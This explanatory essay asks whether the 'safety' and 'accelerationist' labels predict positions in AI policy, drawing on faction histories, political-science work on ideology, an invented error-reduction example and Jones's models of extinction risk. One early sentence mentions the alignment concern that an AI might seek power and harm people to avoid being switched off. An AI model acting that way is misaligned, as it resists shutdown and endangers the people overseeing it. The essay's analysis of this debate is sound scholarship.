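# Do the labels "safety" and "accelerationist" describe positions in AI policy?

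## What the labels mean and where they came from

AI policy covers the laws, official rules and company promises that govern how firms build, test and release artificial intelligence. People who argue about it, especially in the United States, often sort one another into two groups. Safety-focused people give priority to preventing severe harm from AI, even if that slows development somewhat. Accelerationists think faster development and spread of AI is good on balance and should meet few legal barriers. Each label names a general outlook, while a position is a set of answers to specific policy questions. These questions include whether a company should have to test a model before releasing it, whether Congress should pass a preemption law (a national law that overrides state laws), and whether a company may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

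How well a label predicts a position depends partly on what people mean by it, and the meanings have changed a lot in a short time.

### Safety

"AI safety" once referred to practical engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *Doomsday to Utopia* (ITPro Today, 2023) explains that researchers later adopted the term as the name of a new field. These researchers wanted AI systems to do what their programmers intend, a goal they call alignment, and worried that a system might seek power and harm people to avoid being switched off.

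Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the people behind that field back to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members wanted more technology, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who found the list as a teenager, wrote around 1998 that people should reach the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) "as fast as possible". By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning), was at first sceptical of Yudkowsky's institute. It made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since given the cause more than $530 million. Justen discloses that the foundation also funds the journalism centre where he works. He describes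 a split within the safety world over the AI company Anthropic. People around Yudkowsky tend to see it as one more firm building a dangerous technology, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as a cautious developer that can set standards for the rest.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought these worries to people outside specialist forums. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit under the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (Semafor, 2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling the technology, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, did not. Yudkowsky thought a pause was too weak and called for a complete shutdown in *Time* magazine. Later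 that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had not backed the pause, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

As the coalition grew, "safety" came to cover more concerns. Justen adds job loss, concentrated power and the protection of children to the older fear of extinction. By mid-2024 the word had become something like "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but that different speakers use to mean different things. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) makes this comparison.

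Part of this drift can also be measured. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words under single concepts ("safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one) and counted how often each concept appeared each year.

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
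|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The words that appear next to each term are more informative than its total count. They show that "safety" shifted from a technical research problem to procedures and oversight. In 2019 it mostly appeared next to "gym", in references to Safety Gym, a set of benchmark environments for testing whether a learning program could avoid damage while it practised. Between 2020 and 2022, phrases from evaluation and compliance appeared, such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident". "Safety risk" and "safety security committee" followed in 2023 and 2024, and "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025. "Policy" changed meaning in a similar way. Its 143 mentions in 2017 have almost nothing to do with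 government, since in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a "policy" is the program's rule for choosing actions.

These are yearly totals, so some of the rise may only mean that OpenAI published more. But more text should also have raised the count for "ethics", which barely changed. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain the word in any form, and the article that uses it most announces a new compliance officer whose previous job title included it. Wilfley and colleagues read the pattern as ethics-washing, the use of moral language as a substitute for moral constraint. Word counts alone can't prove this, because a company might do the work under another name. They do show that the best-known AI developer speaks to the public about safety and hardly ever about ethics, two words associated with different groups of people.

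### AI ethics, which fits neither label

Work on AI ethics focuses on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The field took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers showed racial bias in facial recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru studied such bias at Google until the company dismissed her in 2020, and Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League. ITPro Today reported that many people in the field think talk of an AI apocalypse overstates what the systems can do and so helps companies market them.

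AI ethics researchers resent the attention that extinction risk gets, though they would seem to belong with safety advocates on a scale from "slow down" to "speed up". Gebru, for example, has told the European Parliament that AI should move more slowly. The two groups also differ in temperament. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as generally fond of technology, but finds contempt for AI products common among the ethics group's present-day allies. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk also implies that a biased hiring system is safe, which ethics researchers have good reason to dislike.

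Gebru and the scholar Émile Torres proposed another grouping. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of beliefs that includes transhumanism, the idea that people can use technology to outgrow human limits, as well as effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people not yet born. A Prospect columnist who shares their criticism applied the term to both safety advocates and accelerationists, describing them as related groups that are preoccupied with the far future and inattentive to the people AI systems hurt now.

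### Accelerationism

In Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), the Accelerationists are revolutionaries who want to lift their society to a higher level through technology. The critical theorist Benjamin Noys adopted the word in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to criticize the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who on his reading wanted to push capitalism and technology to their extremes.

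The left-wing argument for speeding up capitalism is that it will break down sooner. Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, which is hostile to every version of accelerationism, finds this reasoning already in Karl Marx, who told an audience in Brussels in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". The philosopher Nick Land, the main source for the right-wing version, did not hope for a breakdown. He treated capitalism as itself a form of intelligence and wanted to speed up its growth.

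Land's version is the one that reached Silicon Valley. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a post quoted in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis). The accelerationist label, in its current sense, began partly as a joke about the safety label. The name mocks effective altruism, and e/acc's founders had become friends on audio chats where, Beff later said, they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" (*twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023, transcript on diyhpl.us).

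Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine two months after the announcement, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter far from equilibrium tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, that life is one such arrangement, and that evolution favours the forms that do this best. Intelligence lets living things find resources faster. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms of the same sort, and capitalism directs resources to the useful ones. They also argue against top-down control, because regulators work from simple models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and make errors that spread downward. Control also suppresses the variety that lets a population adapt. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and let markets find the uses of a new technology.

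A reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. I think the reply identifies the weakest part of the argument, because physics favouring an outcome gives nobody a reason to help bring it about. The objection doesn't affect the part about control, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. That part is a familiar case against central planning, and a person could accept it without caring about the fate of the universe.

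Most people who encountered the idea did so in another form, the economic argument of Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in the developed world and resources are limited, he concludes that growth has to come from technology, and he sees AI as the nearest thing to a universal problem solver. He writes that slowing AI therefore causes deaths, and he calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder". He counts the people a delayed medicine would have saved but leaves out anyone a hastily built AI system might kill, which is the number his opponents dispute.

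You can tell from the label "accelerationist" whom someone opposes, but not whether they want humans to stay in charge. In the founding notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and Beff calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into other materials. In his manifesto, Andreessen insists that the machine of technology and markets works for people and that people will always be its masters. 404 Media quotes a sentence in which he lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considers hostile, so he treats the two groups that quarrel over the word "safety" as one enemy.

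According to Justen, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at the peak in 2024. He says the investors and founders who moved towards Donald Trump, whom he calls the Tech Right, have taken up the outlook.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto within weeks in an essay of about 10,000 words, as Fortune (2023) reported. He did not pick a side, and his section headings alone show why he is hard to classify. In one heading of *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) states that delaying technology does great harm, and in the next that AI differs fundamentally from other technology and deserves unique care. He proposes "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. Under this approach, people would speed up tools that protect against threats such as infection or computer intrusion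 ahead of tools that help an attacker.

Buterin complained that both existing sides' plans kept "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). A safety advocate might give that power to a regulator or a single careful laboratory, and an accelerationist might give it to whichever company wins. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that Buterin's essay doesn't reduce to a slogan such as "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". Buterin took the accelerationists' suffix even though he had also given money to Yudkowsky's institute.

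### Names people choose and names their opponents use

"Safety", "e/acc" and "d/acc" are labels that people chose for themselves. "Doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, come mostly from opponents, and Studio Dirt also records "safetycel". David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, dismisses calls for more safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Business Standard, *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*). Early in 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in an interview that a "doomer narrative" had done damage (quoted in Deccan Herald, *AI adoption*).

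The meaning of "doomer" has broadened. In April 2023, ITPro Today used it only for people who had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI *will* wipe out human life, and listed them separately from safety researchers. After the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, Prospect applied it to people who believe AI *could* destroy humanity. In September 2026, a guide in The Standard, *Doomers and boosters*, named Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. Amodei warns of catastrophe but also runs a leading AI company, and he would hardly count as a doomer under ITPro Today's definition.

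"Accelerationist" has gone the other way, from Noys's term of criticism to a badge. Even TESCREAL has found a wearer: Andreessen has embraced it.

### How many factions there are

Observers who have classified the participants in the debate disagree on how many groups there are and who belongs in each. Altman is a convenient test case because most of the classifications include him.

| Guide | Groups | Where Altman falls |
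|---|---|---|
| ITPro Today, April 2023 | AI safety; believers in human-level AI; doomers; ethicists | believers in human-level AI |
| Schneier on Security, 2023 | doomsayers; reformers; warriors | warriors |
| The Standard, September 2026 | doomers; accelerationists; a cautious middle | the cautious middle |
| Business Standard, September 2026 | slow down; speed up; in the middle; shifted | shifted |

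Some of the disagreement about Altman reflects changes in his public statements between 2023 and 2026. But the two guides from 2023 already disagree about him, and so do the two from September 2026, which came out within days of each other.

The larger cause seems to be that writers who divide the debate into factions use different criteria. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sort people by what they fear and the vocabulary they use for it. Doomsayers speak of safety and fear extinction, reformers speak of ethics and fear present injustice, and warriors speak of security and fear China or terrorists. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers and describe the doomsayers unkindly. They include no accelerationist faction and place Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate technology among the warriors.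 Their essay appeared shortly before Andreessen's manifesto made the word "accelerationist" hard to leave out.

The New York Times map that Business Standard reprinted three years later sorts executives by how fast they want AI to develop, and politicians by whether they would regulate it. The ethics researchers, one of the three factions of 2023, have no place on it because they aren't defined by the speed they want. The map lists John Thune, the Senate majority leader, under "regulate" although he asks for a "light touch".

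Justen sorts people into "tribes", which must share beliefs, a feeling of comradeship and some institutions, such as conferences, funders or forums. He identifies the safety movement (which has an internal feud), the ethics group, the e/acc crowd, and two rival tribes with a foothold in Trump's White House. These two are the Tech Right and a populist base around Steve Bannon, which fought each other over preemption in 2025. He leaves out Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects both the utopian and the dystopian picture. He considers their view influential, but nobody holds conferences for it or lobbies on its behalf. He also warns that knowing a person's rough tribe is not enough to know exactly what that person believes.

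## What it would take for a label to capture a position

Justen's warning about tribes concerns what a person believes, but people use labels to infer other things as well. On hearing that a researcher is safety-focused, a listener might conclude any of the following:

- a belief about risk, such as a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI kills most people
- a value, such as the weight she gives to people not yet born, or to personal liberty
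- a policy stance, such as wanting a law that requires tests before a company releases a model
- membership of a group, meaning the people who fund her, invite her to conferences and take her side in arguments

Beliefs about risk, policy stances and group membership often go together, but any of them can vary while the others stay the same. Altman and Hassabis endorsed the extinction statement but not the pause, so people who expressed the same belief about risk took different policy stances. Someone can also join a group for a job or for companionship and disagree with much of what it proposes.

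A label captures a position only if it lets an observer who knows nothing else about a person predict their answers to specific policy questions. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s with the labels "liberal" and "conservative", and their methods also work for AI policy labels.

### Constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well an observer who knows one of a person's opinions can predict the others. His example was an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension system. An observer would guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes.

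Converse distinguished this static constraint from dynamic constraint, which is the probability that someone who changes one opinion will feel a need to adjust others. If the opinions grouped under a label had strong static constraint but little dynamic constraint, the label would help an observer predict people's current opinions, but not how they would react on learning that one of their beliefs was false.

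Logic puts surprisingly little constraint on which opinions people combine. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more in favour of tax cuts. Broad premises constrain opinions more. A belief in the survival of the fittest, for example, can link many specific opinions about society. Converse thought social sources mattered most, because people pick up opinions in packages and often learn that two ideas go together without learning why.

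The combination of views a group holds can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, an American sect, lived apart from the world, dressed plainly and practised celibacy. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to distrust technology too, but they prized labour-saving devices and invented a prototype of the washing machine. Assuming that people who fear AI must dislike technology is a similar mistake.

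To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public. He used a coefficient on which 0 means no association between two answers and 1 means a perfect one. It averaged 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among the public for pairs of domestic issues. The averages were 0.39 and 0.11 for the association between an issue and a person's party preference. Kalmoe (2020) reviewed the research and still found signs of real ideology only in a knowledgeable fraction of the public.

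The executives, researchers and lobbyists who argue about AI professionally resemble Converse's candidates more than his voters, so their opinions are probably more closely correlated than the public's. But even among the candidates, the average correlation fell to 0.25 when Converse paired a domestic issue with a foreign one. AI policy includes both kinds of issue, such as liability for faulty products and export controls on chips. A label that predicts views on one may predict views on the other poorly.

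There is also evidence that elites can hold consistent opinions without much dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green (2022) found none in their elite sample. Their follow-up experiment suggests a possible reason for the consistency, which is that elites may be more likely to be chided for expressing positions that don't match. If something similar happens in AI policy, a researcher's consistent views may partly reflect her audience, and a change in her estimate of the risk needn't change her other views.

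### Symbolic and operational ideology

Researchers call the label a person chooses "symbolic ideology", and the overall direction of the policies that person supports "operational ideology". The two often differ. In *Ideology in America*, Ellis and Stimson (2012) describe Americans as more likely to call themselves conservative than liberal, yet wanting government to do and spend more on a range of social problems.

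The mismatch between the political labels people choose and the policies they support is old. In May 1936 Gallup asked Americans which party they would join if there were only two, one conservative and one liberal, and 53 percent chose the conservative one. A few months later Franklin Roosevelt, who called his own programme liberal, won re-election in a landslide. *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate* (Ellis and Stimson, 2009) reports this poll and estimates that as much as a third of the modern electorate chooses a label that conflicts with its policy views, depending on the measure.

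Part of the explanation is that "conservative" has meanings outside politics, such as religious commitment or respect for tradition. According to The Journalist's Resource, Ellis and Stimson sorted Americans who call themselves conservative into groups in a 2011 study. Only 26 percent understood and supported what people commonly mean by conservatism, including its view of government. Another 34 percent had conservative social, cultural or religious values but approved of a number of government programmes and market interventions. For 30 percent, neither their personal nor their political opinions fitted the label.

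Claassen, Tucker and Smith, in *Ideological Labels in America*, checked the pattern with 1,725 people who answered questions on 14 domestic issues in 2011 and 2012. Of those who called themselves conservative, 30.5 percent took liberal positions on balance, while only 4.8 percent of self-described liberals took conservative ones. A fifth of self-described conservatives held a liberal position on education spending and described that position as conservative.

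These people may not be confused. Claassen and colleagues discuss research in which economic and cultural opinions form two dimensions that are only modestly correlated. Because one word has to summarise both, someone who cares mostly about culture could reasonably call herself conservative while wanting a larger welfare state.

"Safety" seems open to the same problem. Almost everyone endorses it, so it can attract people who want very different laws. In the American figures, the less popular label, "liberal", was the more accurate guide to its holders' policies. "Accelerationist" might also be a good guide, since people who choose a label that others dislike may do so because they agree with most of what it implies. That reasoning doesn't extend to "doomer", because opponents usually apply that label.

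### Measuring what a label predicts

One simple test is to count how many wrong guesses a label prevents. Suppose an observer has to guess how each of several people would answer a policy question. Without labels, the best strategy is to guess the most common answer for everyone. With labels, it is to guess the most common answer within each label. The proportional reduction in error is

(errors without the label − errors with the label) ÷ errors without the label

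A result of 1 means the label removes every error, and 0 means it removes none. The statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal developed measures of this kind for categorical data. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), they wanted an analogue to R², the standard statistic for how much a set of predictors improves on guessing the average for every case.

The figures below are invented. They describe ten safety-focused and ten accelerationist actors, who each say whether they favour two policies.

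| Invented question | Safety-focused actors in favour | Accelerationist actors in favour | Errors without the label | Errors with the label | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Restrictions on open-weight models | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Eleven of the 20 actors favour preemption, so guessing "in favour" for everyone produces nine errors. An observer who knows the labels makes three errors, two from guessing "against" for the safety-focused actors and one from guessing "in favour" for the accelerationists.

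On open-weight models, 14 of the 20 actors oppose restrictions, so guessing "against" for everyone produces six errors. Guessing by label also produces six. The safety-focused actors split five to five, so guessing the same position for all of them produces five errors, and the accelerationists add one. The labels therefore don't help predict who would restrict open-weight models, although they are very useful for predicting positions on preemption.

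For comparison, the liberal and conservative labels in the survey that Claassen and colleagues analysed predict people's positions reasonably well. After weighting, 601 people took conservative positions on balance, so guessing "liberal" for everyone gives 601 errors. Guessing from each person's label gives 354, or 41% fewer. The whole improvement comes from people who call themselves conservative. Most self-described moderates and nearly all self-described liberals took liberal positions, so neither label changes the guess.

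A label and an answer can be related even when the reduction is zero. In the invented example, half the safety-focused actors want restrictions on open-weight models, compared with a tenth of the accelerationists. That difference matters to a lobbyist looking for allies, even though it doesn't change the best guess about an individual. A variant of the test detects the difference by having the observer guess each answer as often as it occurs. Knowing the label then lowers expected errors from 8.4 to 6.8 on open-weight models, a reduction of 0.19, and from 9.9 to 5.0 on preemption, a reduction of 0.49.

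The direction of the guess also matters. Suppose the observer has to guess each actor's label. Without knowing the actors' views on open-weight models, the observer gets ten of the 20 wrong. Knowing them, the observer guesses "safety-focused" for the six who want restrictions and "accelerationist" for the other 14, and gets only six wrong, a reduction of 0.40. This may explain why labels feel more reliable than they are. People often hear a policy stance first, such as a call to restrict open-weight models, and correctly guess the speaker's group from it. They then assume they could infer the stance from the group equally well.

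When the test is run on real people, small groups give unstable results. If one more safety-focused actor in the example wanted restrictions, the reduction on open-weight models would jump from 0 to 0.29. The observer also has to assign labels without looking at the answers. If a journalist calls a senator an accelerationist because he voted for preemption, the label is certain to match that vote, and we learn nothing new from the match.

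### The argument that views on AI are plural

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that people should stop sorting the AI debate into two camps. It mainly discusses the ethics and safety camps, and calls the safety camp "Alignment".

Bristow and colleagues begin by claiming that the public debate relies on two stereotypes: an ethics researcher who sees only social problems and dismisses excitement about AI as hype, and an alignment researcher who sees a technical problem and thinks the excitement is justified. They call both caricatures and don't endorse either.

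Bristow and colleagues' next premise is that people disagree about many separate questions, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether open models will pose a significant risk. They accept that the answers may correlate with the two camps, but say that many people combine them in ways that fit neither stereotype.

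This shows that the labels are sometimes wrong, but not how often. In the invented example, three of the 20 actors take a position on preemption that doesn't match their label, yet predicting positions from the label still produces two-thirds fewer errors than predicting without it. Bristow and colleagues cite individuals who don't fit their labels, but a reader would need counts to know whether such people are rare or typical.

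They also argue that both groups want strong regulation, support many of the same proposals, and think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. There are also more than two groups. Bristow and colleagues list e/acc, d/acc, libertarians, open-source developers, security professionals and the startup world, among others. The divide also does not follow party lines, since some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously and others do not.

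The last premise is that thinking in two camps does harm. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict to argue that sorting people into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and reduces the number of "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side on some point. They worry that the stereotypes will become self-fulfilling and that partisan politics will take over the debate. This gives people a reason to avoid the labels even where they predict well. The premise about mixed opinions could also stop being true if people started to conform to their camps. Constraint would then rise, and labels that were poor guides in 2024 would become better ones.

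A one-page version, *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, extends the general lessons to tensions between e/acc and cautious stances on AI development. Some of the argument applies easily, since accelerationists also differ among themselves, as Beff Jezos's post-humanism and Andreessen's manifesto show. The claim about shared policies is harder to apply. Ethics researchers and safety advocates can both support a new regulator while disagreeing about why it is needed. Accelerationists want few legal barriers, so they disagree with safety advocates about the policy itself, and a label is more likely to predict someone's position on it.

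### The reply that one choice matters most

A defender of the labels can accept that opinions vary along many dimensions but argue that some dimensions matter more than others. On this view, the pace of AI development matters most, because it determines how much time people have to deal with everything else. A label that predicts someone's view on pace would then be useful even if it didn't predict their views on many smaller questions.

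Bristow and colleagues give this reply some support. They say that the probability people assign to out-of-control AI is arguably one of the root differences between the ethics and safety groups. This difference contributes to their disagreements about urgency, where resources should go and which regulations are proportionate. It therefore resembles the broad premises that, in Converse's account, hold many narrower opinions together.

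In the invented figures, how much the labels reduce errors depends on how the errors are weighted. Preemption here stands in for the pace of development. If errors on preemption and on open-weight models count equally, the total falls from 15 to nine, a reduction of 0.40. If each error on preemption counts five times as much, the weighted total falls from 51 to 21, a reduction of 0.59. If only errors on preemption count, the reduction is 0.67. The people in this dispute could therefore agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about whether the labels are useful, because they weight the questions differently.

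There is also no neutral way to decide how much weight each policy question gets. Safety advocates think the pace of AI development matters most because haste could be catastrophic, and accelerationists like Andreessen think so because delay causes deaths. But ethics researchers, and writers such as Narayanan and Kapoor who see AI as a normal technology, don't rank pace first. The reply that pace matters most therefore works best for people already in one of the two camps.

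Using these labels to predict people's views on pace risks only repeating what the labels mean, since safety-focused people accept some loss of speed and accelerationists want more of it. A useful label has to predict views on particular measures, because those are what legislators vote on. Even on pace, "safety-focused" covers both Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, and people who want a careful company to stay at the front.

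### Hard cases

Someone might want companies to release AI products quickly and without government approval, but under strict liability, meaning that a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The label "accelerationist" fits her view of the pace, and probably her opposition to mandatory testing, since she would rather let companies choose their own precautions and pay when those fail. The label is misleading about preemption if the national law would override state liability rules she relies on. It may also be misleading about open-weight models, because a developer who can't recall a model might have to pay for harm that strangers do with it, and could decide not to publish it.

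Her support for speed is also conditional. If the expected damages were large, companies would slow down to avoid them, and she would approve. The reply about pace therefore describes her preference correctly for products that cause little harm, but not for the dangerous systems that make pace so important to safety advocates.

Another person opposes AI regulation because he fears concentrated power. He expects that only the largest companies could afford to comply with a licensing system, and that the licensing agency would decide who may build AI. Bristow and colleagues record a related complaint that burdensome rules can protect large corporations from competitors. This person votes with the accelerationists against licences and restrictions on open-weight models. Yet he may think catastrophe quite likely, and he may oppose preemption because it moves power from the states to Washington.

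The label doesn't reveal his view of the pace either, because he might want to slow the largest training runs, which only a few companies can pay for, but want small models to spread as fast as possible. His belief about risk resembles a safety advocate's, his votes on licensing resemble an accelerationist's, and his friends may be open-source developers who use neither label. The plural view describes him much better than the reply does.

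The reply is stronger in the case of an ethics researcher who wants AI development to slow down but considers concern about extinction a distraction. Someone who called her safety-focused would correctly predict her view of the pace but misjudge her belief about risk. That error would matter if strong evidence emerged that people could reliably control advanced AI. A safety advocate would then have a reason to accept faster development, but the ethics researcher would have very little reason to, because her objection concerns what companies and governments do with systems they already control.

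## Why the same estimates of risk and benefit can support opposite policies

Two people can agree on every factual question, including the probability that AI kills everyone, and still want opposite laws, because policy choices depend on values as well as estimates. People who disagree about the facts can also support the same policy, as when a safety advocate and an ethics researcher both want AI development to slow down but disagree about the risk of extinction.

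The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named one of these values the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%. Suppose he and a colleague whose parameter is 0.1% both estimate the risk at 1%. He would support continuing development and she would oppose it, and no experiment on an AI system could settle their disagreement.

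A limit of 2% is hard to argue for or against without knowing where it came from. A person presumably accepts some risk because she expects something in return, so her limit should depend on how much she values what AI offers. The economist Charles Jones built a model that derives the limit this way.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), models an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g each year but also has a yearly probability δ of ending the human race. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it. If people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T in effect measures how heavily society uses AI.

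After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c in a year, and set the wellbeing of the dead at zero. Society should then choose the T that makes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible. Another year of AI adds about g × u′(c)c to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a δ chance of losing u(c) altogether. Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss, which happens when

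u(c) ÷ (u′(c)c) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for Americans today. He starts from estimates that a 40-year-old's life is worth around $10 million, spreads that over 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, and divides by annual consumption of about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

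Jones sets g at 10%, five times the normal American growth rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries two values for δ, 1% and 2%, and calls them "completely made up". With δ at 1%, the right side of the equation is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on a parameter γ, which economists call risk aversion. It measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person gets richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

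When γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. The value of a year of life reaches 10 after about 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher than today and the chance of extinction is 4%.

Each cell in the table gives the best number of years to run the AI and the resulting total chance of extinction. The 1% and 2% columns contain Jones's results, and the other two apply his formula to hazards he didn't use.

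| Risk aversion | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 140 years, 50% | 40 years, 33% | 7 years, 10% | 0 years |
| γ = 2 | 11 years, 5% | 4.5 years, 4% | 0.9 years, 1% | 0 years |
| γ = 3 | 6 years, 3% | 2.4 years, 2% | 0.5 years, 1% | 0 years |

At a hazard of 1%, people who agree on all the facts want to run the AI for anywhere from 2.4 to 40 years, depending on their values. At 2%, they all want to stop immediately, because g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6. Differences in values therefore have a large effect on how long people want to run the AI when the hazard is low, but no effect once it passes about 1.7%. The top row also shows that halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% raises the total risk that a person with logarithmic utility accepts from a third to a half, because she uses the safer technology for much longer.

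The caution in the lower rows comes from a ceiling on wellbeing. With γ at 2, a person's wellbeing today is 6, and infinite consumption would only raise it to 7, so she would be risking all 6 to gain at most 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which faster growth raises the danger. When risk aversion is above 1 and the danger has an upper limit, the best policy allows very little extinction risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing as a guide, because a society that followed it would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

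Even people with the same γ can disagree if their incomes differ. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should be more willing to take the risk. With γ at 2 and a hazard of 2%, his formula implies that the average American would stop immediately, while someone who lives on half as much would continue for about five years.

### What changes if AI also lengthens lives

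Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. If people survive, they get faster growth and perhaps a lower death rate. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
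|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone whose γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, whereas replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk come "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. Extra years of life aren't subject to the limit that makes extra consumption nearly worthless. If AI halved the death rate and growth stayed at its normal 2%, the acceptable risk under his formula would still be about 26%.

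So unless a person has nearly logarithmic preferences, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical benefits. In Jones's model, Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths therefore supports an accelerationist policy much better than his claim about growth does.

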